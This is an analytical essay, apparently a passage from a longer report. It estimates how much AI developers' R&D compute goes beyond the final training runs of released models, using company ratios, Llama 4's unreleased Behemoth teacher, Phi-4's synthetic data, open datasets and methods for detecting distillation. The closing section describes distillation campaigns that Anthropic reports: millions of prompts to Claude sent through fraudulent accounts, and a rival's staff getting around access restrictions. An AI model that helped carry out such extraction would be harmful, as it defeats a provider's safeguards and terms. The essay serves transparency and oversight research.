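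MiniMax has the highest share of the three, largely because of Hailuo 02, a video generator. MiniMax disclosed too little about its training for a precise estimate, so Denain and Wu gave it a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They describe this as about 40% of MiniMax's total for final runs, although $18 million is 56% of the $32 million implied by the published share. (Medians from a simulation do not have to add up, which may explain part of the difference.)

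They defend the estimate by noting that Hailuo earned 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025 and that companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models. This makes a very low figure less likely, but revenue is a poor guide to whether a run cost $10 million or $40 million. With the other models held at their central estimates, MiniMax's final-run share would be about 16% at the low end of the Hailuo range and about 48% at the high end.

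Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4 to 23.5%. This understates the share for MiniMax's other models, because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final training from the numerator but could not remove its experiments from the denominator. If Hailuo's share of R&D compute equaled its share of revenue, the corrected figure would be 18%.

### Why a company's ratio does not apply to its models

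R&D compute covers much more than the models released that year. It includes basic research, models the company never releases and early work on later products. Even a full-size model counts as research if the company trains it but never releases it. The final runs also exclude models sold directly to customers without a public release, though Denain and Wu doubt that this affects the results much.

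Suppose a company spent $100 million a year on R&D compute for two years and released one model, whose final run took place in the second year and cost $40 million. Final runs made up 0% of the company's spending in the first year, 40% in the second and 20% over both. If half of the remaining $160 million went into a different product, the company spent $120 million on compute for the released model, and the final run made up 33% of that.

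Multiplying the cost of GPT-4.5's final run by OpenAI's ratio of 10.4 raises the same problem. The result is about $4.1 billion, which would mean that one model accounted for four fifths of the company's R&D compute in 2024. OpenAI was also developing its first reasoning models that year. Their final runs were probably cheap, but the method was new and must have needed many experiments. Scaling every model by the same ratio assigns most of that research to GPT-4.5.

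The company figures therefore cannot replace project records such as Olmo 3's, but they show that most of commercial developers' R&D compute spending, including that of one developer with a budget of billions, goes to work other than the final runs of released models. An inspector who had the weights of every model OpenAI released in the window and knew exactly how each was trained could account for only about a tenth of the company's R&D compute spending.

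### Can followers skip the experiments?

A company at the frontier has to test many ideas to find the few that work at scale. Denain and Wu consider whether companies behind the frontier can avoid much of this testing. They can read published papers, hear rumours, train on the outputs of leading models or study those models' behaviour. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. If followers need fewer experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their R&D compute.

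Developers have sometimes copied AI advances quickly. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies built their own reasoning models within months, in some cases with several times less training compute.

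According to the essay, copying alone probably isn't enough to close a tenfold gap in compute. A follower still has to work out which details matter and then run its own training, while the leader moves on. Leading companies also learn from smaller ones by reading their papers and hiring their staff. Training on a leader's outputs probably helps followers more and, by the essay's guess, could narrow the gap several-fold. But MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not removed the need for experiments.

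The three company shares provide little evidence either way. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, as the argument predicts, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Z.ai is also a follower, yet its share of 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%. MiniMax's lead depends heavily on the estimate for its Hailuo models, and without them its share is almost the same as Z.ai's. Denain and Wu conclude that the evidence does not settle the question.

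Data from more companies might not settle it either, because copying can also make the final run cheaper. Suppose a leader spends $90 million on experiments and $10 million on the final run. A follower that spends $40 million on experiments and $5 million on the final run saves more than half of the total, but its final run's share is 11%, close to the leader's 10%. A high share can also have other causes. For example, a small company may not have enough money for more experiments after paying for a competitive final run.

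### GPT-5: a smaller final run and a larger budget

The compute used in a company's final training runs can fall while its total spending on R&D compute rises. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that the final training of GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less compute than that of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous flagship. Meanwhile, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

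The final run shrank because OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could reduce the pre-training needed to reach a given level of performance about tenfold. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs at least as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind, so the cost of final training falls from $202 million to $22 million.

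OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it lacked the time and compute for the experiments, since post-training needs a lot of testing and each test takes longer on a larger model. Doing so would also have needed more high-quality training data than OpenAI had ready. Competition, especially from Anthropic's coding models, pushed OpenAI towards a smaller model that it could release sooner.

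Epoch AI concludes that total development compute was probably higher for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. This is plausible, but Epoch AI infers a model's total from a company's budget, and the $9 billion also paid for other products and for work on GPT-5's successors. GPT-5's total could be lower in dollars only if its share of the budget was less than five ninths of GPT-4.5's share. The budget still grows under four-year rather than two-year amortisation, which would raise the 2024 total to only $7 billion.

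Later estimates support the larger budget for 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and R&D took about half of its compute in 2025. These figures imply that OpenAI spent about $8 billion on R&D compute that year.

Ranking GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 by the compute in their final runs would place GPT-5 lower and leave out the growth in research behind it. Epoch AI expected the decline in training compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more than either model.

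### What companies have disclosed since

When Denain and Wu published their estimates in March 2026, they hoped that stock market listings by SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI would provide better data. SpaceX and Anthropic have since published listing documents, but the figures reported from them are more useful for estimating total spending than spending on final runs.

On 20 May, SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the American registration document for a listing. Huxiu's *SpaceX公布招股书，目标估值高达2万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, says the AI business had revenue of $818 million, an operating loss of $2.47 billion and capital spending of $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending buys equipment that will last for years, and SpaceX rents some of its computing capacity to other companies, including Anthropic. These figures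 therefore do not show how much compute xAI's researchers used or how much went into final runs.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026) on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that this expense almost quadrupled from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, divides the 2026 amount between R&D, which took most of it, and serving customers, which took less than a third. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, which would leave about $6.5 billion. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for R&D computing and infrastructure, but that exceeds the filing's total for compute.)

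This split does not separate final runs from other research. If Anthropic's share for final runs were between OpenAI's 9.6% and MiniMax's 22.6%, those runs would have cost between $0.6 billion and $1.5 billion in those six months, and the R&D total does not narrow that range.

Anthropic has also proposed that AI companies regularly publish how they allocate compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's own use. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), safety work took about 6% of R&D compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, and research driven by AI systems took about 12%. These categories are based on the work's purpose and who did it, so either could include final runs and experiments. A company that can sort its compute this way could probably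 also report the share used for final runs, but one week of data would be too short. Large runs last for months, so the share could be very high in one week and close to zero in another.

OpenAI has not yet gone public, and Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, puts its listing in 2027. The best estimate of how OpenAI divides its R&D compute still depends on press reports about investor documents from 2024.

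## Llama 4: a released student and an unreleased teacher

Company accounts combine the compute behind one model with the compute for the company's other work. Meta's Llama 4 family allows a separate estimate of one hidden part, the compute used to train the teacher model. In April 2025, Meta released the weights of two models, Scout and Maverick, and described a third, Behemoth, whose outputs it had used in training them. Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, which probably took about 23 times as much compute to train as Maverick.

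### Compute for the three models

Scout, Maverick and Behemoth are all mixture-of-experts models. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gives 17 billion active parameters each for Scout and Maverick and 288 billion for Behemoth. The token counts for the released models come from Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* reproduces. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives the same counts but cites the same card, so it is not an independent check.

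Meta said the overall training mixture contained more than 30 trillion tokens but did not specify how much of it Behemoth had processed, and Behemoth was still training at the time. The table uses 30 trillion as an assumed value for Behemoth.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute, 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
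| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Behemoth | nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The training compute figures for the released models are consistent with their reported chip time. The model card reports 7.38 million H100 GPU-hours of pre-training. The GPU rental company Vast attributes 5.0 million of them to Scout in *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, which leaves 2.4 million for Maverick. Each chip would then have averaged 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for Scout and 2.6 × 10¹⁴ for Maverick. These rates are plausible compared with the 3.9 × 10¹⁴ that Meta reports for Behemoth.

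At that speed, with no crashes or slow periods, Behemoth's run would take 37 million GPU-hours, or about 48 days on the 32,000 GPUs Meta used. That is five times the GPU-hours used for the two released models combined.

### What became of Behemoth

Meta initially planned to release Behemoth too. In May 2025, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Meta had postponed the release to "fall or later" because engineers were struggling to improve the model substantially. Analytics India Magazine later said a release was unlikely any time soon. In the technical notes *Llama 4*, Lockwood concludes that Meta abandoned the model because it performed poorly.

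Meta's next model, Muse Spark, came out about a year after Llama 4 with closed weights, according to *Life After Llama*. Meta's next open model, Muse Glimmer, followed in August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) notes that Meta's previous open model had come out more than a year earlier, so Meta had not released Behemoth in between.

Meta did not release Behemoth's weights, so an inspector cannot count its parameters or measure its loss. The estimate of 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP depends entirely on what Meta chose to publish about the model, which it later dropped.

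### How a student learns from a teacher

In ordinary pre-training, the target for each prediction is the one token that came next in the text. If q(a) is the probability that the model gives to token a, the loss is:

loss = −log q(actual next token)

Distillation replaces that single token with the teacher's probabilities, p(a), for every token in the vocabulary:

loss = −Σ p(a) · log q(a)

Suppose the text reads "She poured the soup into a" and continues with "bowl". Ordinary training rewards the model only for predicting "bowl". A teacher might give "bowl" 60%, "pot" 20%, "cup" 10% and "cloud" almost nothing. The student learns more from each token this way, because it sees how well each word fits instead of having to infer that from many similar sentences. Meta trained Maverick on both the actual next tokens and the teacher's probabilities, and changed their relative weight during training.

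The extra information requires a forward pass through the teacher. For Behemoth, that takes 5.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token (2 × 288 billion). Training Maverick on the same token takes 1.0 × 10¹¹ FLOP (6 × 17 billion). Producing the target therefore takes more than five times as much compute as training Maverick on it.

Meta avoided most of this expense through what it calls codistillation. Behemoth had to run forward passes on the training text anyway, for its own training, and Meta used the outputs as targets for Maverick. It ran additional forward passes only for data that was new in Maverick's training. (Meta credits Behemoth with improving both released models but describes codistillation only for Maverick.)

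Meta reports that codistillation covered most of Maverick's training data, which also gives a rough lower limit for Behemoth's compute. If Maverick saw each piece of text only once, Behemoth must have processed more than 11 trillion tokens, which takes at least 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

### When distillation saves compute

The most thorough study of this question comes mainly from researchers at Apple. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they kept the teachers fixed and varied the students' size and training length. In another they did the reverse. They then fitted a formula for the student's loss, which has this general form:

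L_S = L_T + g · (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, and N_S and D_S are the student's parameters and training tokens. The bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The factor g measures how hard the teacher is to imitate, and it depends on L_T and on the loss the student would have reached without a teacher. The teacher's size and training length affect the prediction only through L_T. The formula predicted losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

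A better teacher lowers L_T but raises g, because a weak student matches a very capable teacher's predictions poorly. Beyond some point, g rises by more than L_T falls, so a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

Busbridge and colleagues used the formula to compare distillation with ordinary training at equal compute. Distillation came out ahead only if two conditions held:

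- The student's training stays below a certain amount of compute or data, which is higher for larger students. Beyond it, ordinary training catches up.
- The teacher already exists, or the developer will also use it for something else.

If the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, the teacher's compute cancels the saving from distillation. For a student of a given size, spending the whole budget on ordinary training always gave a lower loss than splitting it between teacher and student.

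On this evidence, training Behemoth only to produce Maverick would have been wasteful. When the budget includes both the teacher's training and its forward passes, the best teacher is only slightly larger than the student. Behemoth had 17 times Maverick's active parameters. Meta's choice makes more sense given that it wanted Behemoth as a product, trained more than one student, and got most of the targets from forward passes it was already running.

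Another possible reason for distillation is a shortage of good text. Spending Behemoth's compute on ordinary training for Maverick would have required about 530 trillion tokens, roughly 18 times the 30 trillion in Meta's mixture. A developer that runs out of good text before it runs out of chips may choose distillation even if it takes more compute. The Apple experiments cannot settle whether Meta's approach was efficient, because Maverick trained on more than 40 times as many tokens as their longest run.

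### Three ways to charge the teacher to the student

How much of Behemoth's compute belongs to Maverick depends on an accounting rule. Busbridge and colleagues' compute formula separates the possible charges. With the usual approximation of 2N FLOP for a forward pass, it becomes:

total = 6 · N_S · D_S (student training) + 2 · N_T · D_S (teacher's forward passes) + 6 · N_T · D_T (teacher training)

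N_T and D_T are the teacher's active parameters and training tokens. The table applies different rules to Maverick. The full total-to-final ratios would be higher because the table leaves out post-training and all experiments.

| Rule | Charge for Behemoth | Maverick's total | Total-to-final ratio | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 0 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 | 0% |
| Teacher's training in full | 5.2 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 24 | 96% |
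| Training divided equally between Scout and Maverick | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 92% |
| Training divided by the students' token counts | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.2 | 89% |
| Forward passes for all of Maverick's tokens | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.6 | 85% |
| Forward passes for new data only, if that was 10% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 | 36% |

If Maverick's total includes all the compute used to train its teacher, Behemoth, it measures how much computation was needed to produce Maverick in its present form. But doing the same for Scout would count Behemoth twice, and the two models' totals would add up to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, when Meta used only about 5.8 × 10²⁵ to train all three. Forward passes that were already part of Behemoth's training also should not be counted again.

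Dividing the teacher's compute among its students avoids double counting, but a student's share can change after its release. If Meta had trained eight more students from Behemoth, Maverick's equal share would have fallen from 2.6 × 10²⁵ to 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although Maverick itself would not have changed. Releasing Behemoth would have complicated the division further, because Meta could then have assigned most of the training compute to Behemoth as a product. After the cancellation, Behemoth resembles a failed run as much as a teacher, and its students are the only released models to which its compute can be assigned.

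Counting only the teacher's forward passes measures the extra compute used for teaching. If the teacher processes every token in the student's training, the ratio is 1 + N_T / (3 · N_S), which does not depend on the token counts. For Scout and Maverick it is 6.6. Codistillation made the actual extra compute much smaller, because Meta needed separate passes for less than half of Maverick's data. That puts the ratio between 1 and 3.8.

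A rule that ignores the teacher's training, like the EU's exclusion of parent models, is easier to apply, but it lets a developer leave most of its compute uncounted by using it on a model it never releases. Whether the teacher's training is included changes Llama 4 Maverick's total by a factor of 24, far more than any plausible error in its token count would.

### Can an inspector detect the teacher?

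Since comparing weights cannot reveal a teacher, researchers look for similarities in behaviour, starting from a list of candidate teachers.

In *Who Taught You That?* (2025), Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues compared the writing of students and candidate teachers on tasks such as summarisation. Shared word sequences did not reliably identify the teacher, but students tended to reproduce their teachers' grammatical patterns. In *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025), Shi, Zheng and colleagues used the student's weights to create test inputs, then compared the student's outputs with each candidate's. They tested the method on image classifiers and image generators, not on language models.

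The strongest results for language models come from Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*. Their method also needs a reference model, ideally an earlier version of the student from before the distillation:

1. Each candidate teacher answers the same set of prompts.
2. The inspector measures how well the student predicts each answer, as an average loss per token.
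3. The inspector measures the same loss for the reference model.
4. The candidate's score is the reference model's loss minus the student's loss. The candidate with the highest score is the most likely teacher.

The subtraction matters because some teachers write text that is easy for any model to predict. The researchers fine-tuned small models on the outputs of three teachers and kept the 19 students that had improved. The method picked the right teacher from four candidates every time. Using the student's loss alone, without the reference model, never identified two of the three teachers. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it.

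Deciding whether a model had any teacher on the list is harder. Rawat and colleagues set a threshold for how far the top candidate must lead the next one. The threshold was right in 85.5% of cases on the models used to set it, but in only 53.6% on the public models, barely better than a coin toss. Recalibrating on other students of the same teacher raised the public-model figure to 92.9%. In the controlled experiments, accuracy was 60.5% for teachers absent from the calibration data.

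The method also depends on seeing a reasoning model's full output. When the researchers hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and kept only its final answers, identification fell from 100% to zero. Users of many commercial models see only a summary of the reasoning.

Llama 4 lacks most of what the method needs. An inspector cannot query Behemoth, so Behemoth cannot be on the list of candidates. Meta distilled Maverick during pre-training, while the experiments covered only fine-tuning by a single teacher at the end of training. Llama 4 also has no obvious reference model, because Scout and Maverick were Meta's first mixture-of-experts models and no released version of Maverick predates the distillation. Rawat and colleagues had a similar problem with OpenAI's GPT-OSS models and called their conclusions about those models highly uncertain.

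Even if the inspector correctly identified the teacher, they would learn only its name. The teacher's parameter and token counts would still have to come from its developer.

An inspector also cannot infer the teacher's compute from the student's unusually good performance, because a scaling law for ordinary training would attribute that performance to more tokens. Suppose Maverick's data term would have been 0.10 without a teacher, distillation lowered its loss by 0.03, and β is 0.3. The inspector would then calculate a data term of 0.07 and estimate 72 trillion tokens instead of 22 trillion. The resulting compute estimate, 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would be more than three times too high for Maverick's final run but only about a seventh of the total with Behemoth's compute counted in full. Measuring the loss more accurately would not correct either error.

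### Muse Glimmer: a teacher released after its student

Muse Glimmer, the open model from August 2026, has 30 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) states that the model is "distilled from Muse Spark". According to Verdict, Meta used the output probabilities of the teacher, Muse Spark, in pre-training. In post-training it added on-policy distillation, in which the student writes answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token in them.

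According to Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Glimmer's teacher was available only through Meta's paid interface when Glimmer came out. Two months later Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark, which PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies as 1.2. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion total parameters, with 42 billion active.

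If the version that taught Glimmer was the same size, running it forward on every training token would give a total-to-final ratio of 1 + 42 / (3 × 30), or about 1.5. Counting the teacher's full training compute instead would give 2.4 if both models trained on the same number of tokens, and 5.2 if the teacher trained on three times as many. These ratios are far below Maverick's because Glimmer is much closer to its teacher in active size.

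The release of Muse Spark's weights lets an inspector determine the teacher's parameter count, N, and test the model as a candidate teacher. Whether the ratio is 2.4 or 5.2 depends on the teacher's token count, which still has to come from Meta.

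## Phi-4: training data written by other models

A teacher model can also pass on its abilities by writing text for a student to train on. Microsoft used this method for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter language model introduced in December 2024. More than half of Phi-4's pre-training data was synthetic. Microsoft has described how it made this data but not how much compute that took. Any estimate depends on the size of the models that wrote the text and how much text Microsoft threw away, both of which are unknown.

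### From seeds to training text

Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe 50 broad types of synthetic dataset, each with its own source material and prompts. A typical pipeline has four steps:

1. Microsoft selects seeds, which are passages or questions for a model to build on. It looks for web pages, books and code with educational value, splits them into passages, and scores each passage for its facts and reasoning.
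2. The generator, the model that writes the data, turns each seed into an exercise, a discussion or a reasoning problem, often over several prompts.
3. A model criticises its own draft and then improves it.
4. Microsoft filters the results, for example by running generated code against tests.

Selecting some of the training data requires generating more text. A model writes several independent answers to each question collected from websites. Microsoft drops the question if all the answers agree, because it is too easy, or if they are entirely inconsistent, because it is too hard or unclear. For the remaining questions, Microsoft treats the most common answer as correct. For code, a model writes an instruction that might have led to an existing snippet, and Microsoft keeps the pair only if code regenerated from the instruction closely matches the original.

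Selection like this takes extra compute, because the rejected answers also have to be generated, but it can make the data better than the generator's typical output. Phi-4 scored higher than GPT-4o, the OpenAI model named in the report as its teacher, on graduate-level science questions (56.1 against 50.6) and competition mathematics (80.4 against 74.6).

### Compute for the final run

Microsoft pre-trained Phi-4 on about 10 trillion tokens and then trained it on another 250 billion to handle longer text. By the 6ND formula:

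6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP (pre-training)

6 × (14 × 10⁹) × (0.25 × 10¹²) = 2.1 × 10²² FLOP (mid-training)

The total is 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and fine-tuning on 8 billion tokens adds less than 0.1%. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, gives the training time as 21 days on 1,920 H100s, or 968,000 GPU-hours. That implies about 24% utilisation, below the 28% for Olmo 3's larger model.

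The amount of synthetic text is less clear. Abdin and colleagues put it at about 400 billion tokens before repetition, but their table of pre-training data gives different numbers:

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Web pages rewritten by a model | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic data | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
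| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Books, papers and other acquired text | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

The second and third rows add up to 580 billion tokens, and the report does not explain the difference. The calculations below use 400 billion.

### Compute for generating the data

Applied to generated data, the 2ND formula becomes:

generation compute = 2 · N_g · D_kept · k

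N_g is the generator's number of active parameters, D_kept is the number of tokens kept in the dataset, and k is the rejection factor, the number of tokens generated for each token kept. If the developer keeps everything, k is 1. If a model writes a 1,000-token draft, a 300-token critique and a 1,000-token revision, and only the revision goes into the dataset, k is 2.3. If a filter then rejects half of the revisions, k rises to 4.6.

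Microsoft has not disclosed N_g or k for Phi-4. The table is an illustration that assumes a generator with 200 billion active parameters.

| k | Tokens generated | Generation compute | Relative to the final run | Hidden share from generation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.19 | 16% |
| 5.4 | 2.2 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 4 trillion | 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.9 | 65% |

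Generation uses more compute than the final run when k exceeds 3 · N · D / (N_g · D_kept), which is 5.4 here. The threshold would be 7.4 with 290 billion synthetic tokens and 3.7 with 580 billion. The size of the generator matters more, since the threshold would be 54 with 20 billion active parameters and 1.1 with a trillion.

Repeating the synthetic data kept the compute needed to generate it relatively low. Phi-4 trained on most of this data about 14 times, but the generator had to produce it only once. If Microsoft had filled the same 40% of pre-training with unrepeated synthetic text, the assumed generator would have needed 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP even at k = 1.

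The formula also leaves out the tokens that the generator reads, such as the web page it rewrites or the draft it revises. Processing an input token takes about as much arithmetic as generating an output token, so rewriting a page at the same length takes about twice the compute the formula gives.

k can be high even when generating the data takes little compute. For one round of preference tuning, Microsoft looked for single tokens that made a correct answer much more or less likely. It found them by having a model finish the same answer many times from different points. Each training pair contained one good token and one bad one. If a model of Phi-4's size wrote 1,000 completions of 500 tokens for each pair, k would be 250,000, but producing all of the roughly 250,000 pairs would take only 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.4% of the final run.

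Microsoft also used compute to decide how much synthetic data to include. It tested mixtures by training 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, which comes to 4.2 × 10²² FLOP per test. The report gives results for four mixtures that Microsoft rejected, and testing those four took about a fifth as much compute as the final run. The report also mentions many other tests.

### Why the weights cannot show k

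Suppose two developers train the same model on the same 400 billion synthetic tokens, but one kept everything its generator produced and the other kept only a tenth. With the same settings and random seed, the two runs produce identical weights, although the second developer used ten times as much compute on generation. A complete training transcript would not reveal this difference either, because it contains only the data that the developer kept.

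An inspector cannot reliably infer k from the quality of the data or of the finished model, because a better generator or prompt can improve the data without any increase in k. Stricter filtering also may not produce better training data. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 outputs from each of two small models that rewrote web pages as mathematics problems. All of Qwen3's outputs contained both a problem and a solution, while only 68% of SmolLM2's contained a complete solution. A strict filter would have favoured Qwen3, but models trained on SmolLM2's data performed better, probably because its text was more varied.

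### What open projects have measured

The French company Pleias has published a detailed record of the compute behind SYNTH, a synthetic dataset of almost 80 billion tokens based mainly on about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* (2026) counts every related job on the cluster, apart from two comparison models trained on ordinary text:

| Work | H100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Generation | 10,804 |
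| Training | 4,936 |
| Fine-tuning, evaluation and embeddings | 305 |
| Total | 16,044 |

Producing the final dataset took 6,145 of these hours, so at least 4,659 hours of generation, more than two fifths, must have gone into text that Pleias did not include. Training a 594-million-parameter model on the dataset took only 843 hours.

Even this record is not enough to determine k. One of the generators Pleias used had 12 billion parameters. If a model of that size had written all 80 billion tokens and Pleias had kept everything, the formula would give 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. *It's All Training* estimates 4.4 × 10²¹ FLOP from the GPU-hours, assuming 20% utilisation. The difference could mean that the generators processed 2.3 tokens for each one kept, or that Pleias kept everything and utilisation was about 9%.

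Totals for the same project also vary with what they include. Pleias's release post, *SYNTH* (2025), gave 20,000 GPU-hours for the whole project and fewer than 1,000 for the final runs, which would make the hidden share at least 95%. Pleias's later paper gives a smaller total even though it covers more models. Niklaus and colleagues give 4,000 hours for generating SYNTH, well below either figure in that paper.

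Niklaus and colleagues also built a dataset, FinePhrase, and compared its cost with that of REWIRE, an earlier dataset of rewritten web text:

| Dataset | Generator | Tokens | H100 GPU-hours | Tokens per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, final dataset | Several small models | 80 billion | 6,145 | 13 million |
| FinePhrase | 1.7 billion parameters | 486 billion | 14,700 | 33 million |
| REWIRE | 70 billion parameters | 400 billion | 352,000 | 1.1 million |

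REWIRE used 24 times as many GPU-hours as FinePhrase to produce fewer tokens, mainly because its generator was 41 times as large. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from generators above about a billion parameters for most kinds of rewriting. That finding may not apply to Phi-4's data, which involved more demanding work, such as solving problems and criticising drafts.

REWIRE's hours also suggest that generation could match Phi-4's final run in GPU-hours with nothing discarded (k = 1), although matching it in FLOP would require k = 5.4. At k = 1, REWIRE's generator ran at about 4.5% utilisation. At the same rate, writing 400 billion tokens with the assumed 200-billion-parameter generator would take about 1.0 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the 968,000 for Phi-4's final run.

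Some of the compute used to develop a dataset can also be hidden. Hugging Face, which led the work on FinePhrase, ran 90 experiments to find the recipe and used 12.7 GPU-years, or about 111,000 GPU-hours. That is more than seven times the GPU time needed to generate the final dataset.

### One dataset, many models

Pleias trained four models on SYNTH and assigned each a quarter of the GPU-hours spent generating the final dataset. The 594-million-parameter model used 843 GPU-hours for training and was assigned 1,536 for generation, which gives a total-to-final ratio of 2.8 and a hidden share of 65%. Assigning all the generation hours to this model would raise the ratio to 8.3 and the hidden share to 88%. Neither calculation includes the experiments.

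As with Behemoth and its students, each share would shrink if someone trained another model. Meta knew which students it had trained, but SYNTH is public, so Pleias may never learn who used it. Idahl argues in *Open LLM Projects Should Allocate More Compute for Data Than Training* that a good dataset remains useful over several generations of models, while individual models are often out of date within months. If so, a fair division would require forecasting future use.

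The compute used for MultiSynt, a European project to build an open multilingual dataset, would be especially hard to divide among models because developers outside the project are meant to use the dataset too. OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* (2025) announced an allocation of 3 million GPU-hours on an Italian supercomputer. The OpenEuroLLM plan reserves half of that for large-scale generation, which is as much as fifteen of the project's planned training runs for 8-billion-parameter models.

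The synthetic data may also come from a different company. For the Trinity models from the American developer Arcee AI, the data firm DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, according to Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* (2026) puts the compute for this at more than a million GPU-hours, on clusters of up to 2,048 H100s. An inspector who examined only the clusters that trained the Trinity models could miss all of it. Two of the three models shared one 10-trillion-token mixture, which reused the dataset of an earlier Arcee model, so even with both companies' records, an inspector would have to choose how to divide the GPU-hours among the models.

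### Text taken from a competitor's model

A developer can also get training data by sending prompts to a competitor's model, and the competitor's chips then do the generation. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale with its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

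| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding and computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers and rewording politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic said it caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

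Anthropic describes distillation as a legitimate and widely used method, but complains that the companies broke its terms of service and its ban on access from China. Fortune (2026) asked where the line lies between theft and standard industry practice.

The attributions rest on Anthropic's own evidence, such as IP addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Anthropic described this evidence but did not publish the underlying logs. It also has a stake in the matter because it supports export controls on chips and presents the campaigns as an argument for them. Other companies made similar accusations. According to Just Security, three leading American developers disclosed extraction that February, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

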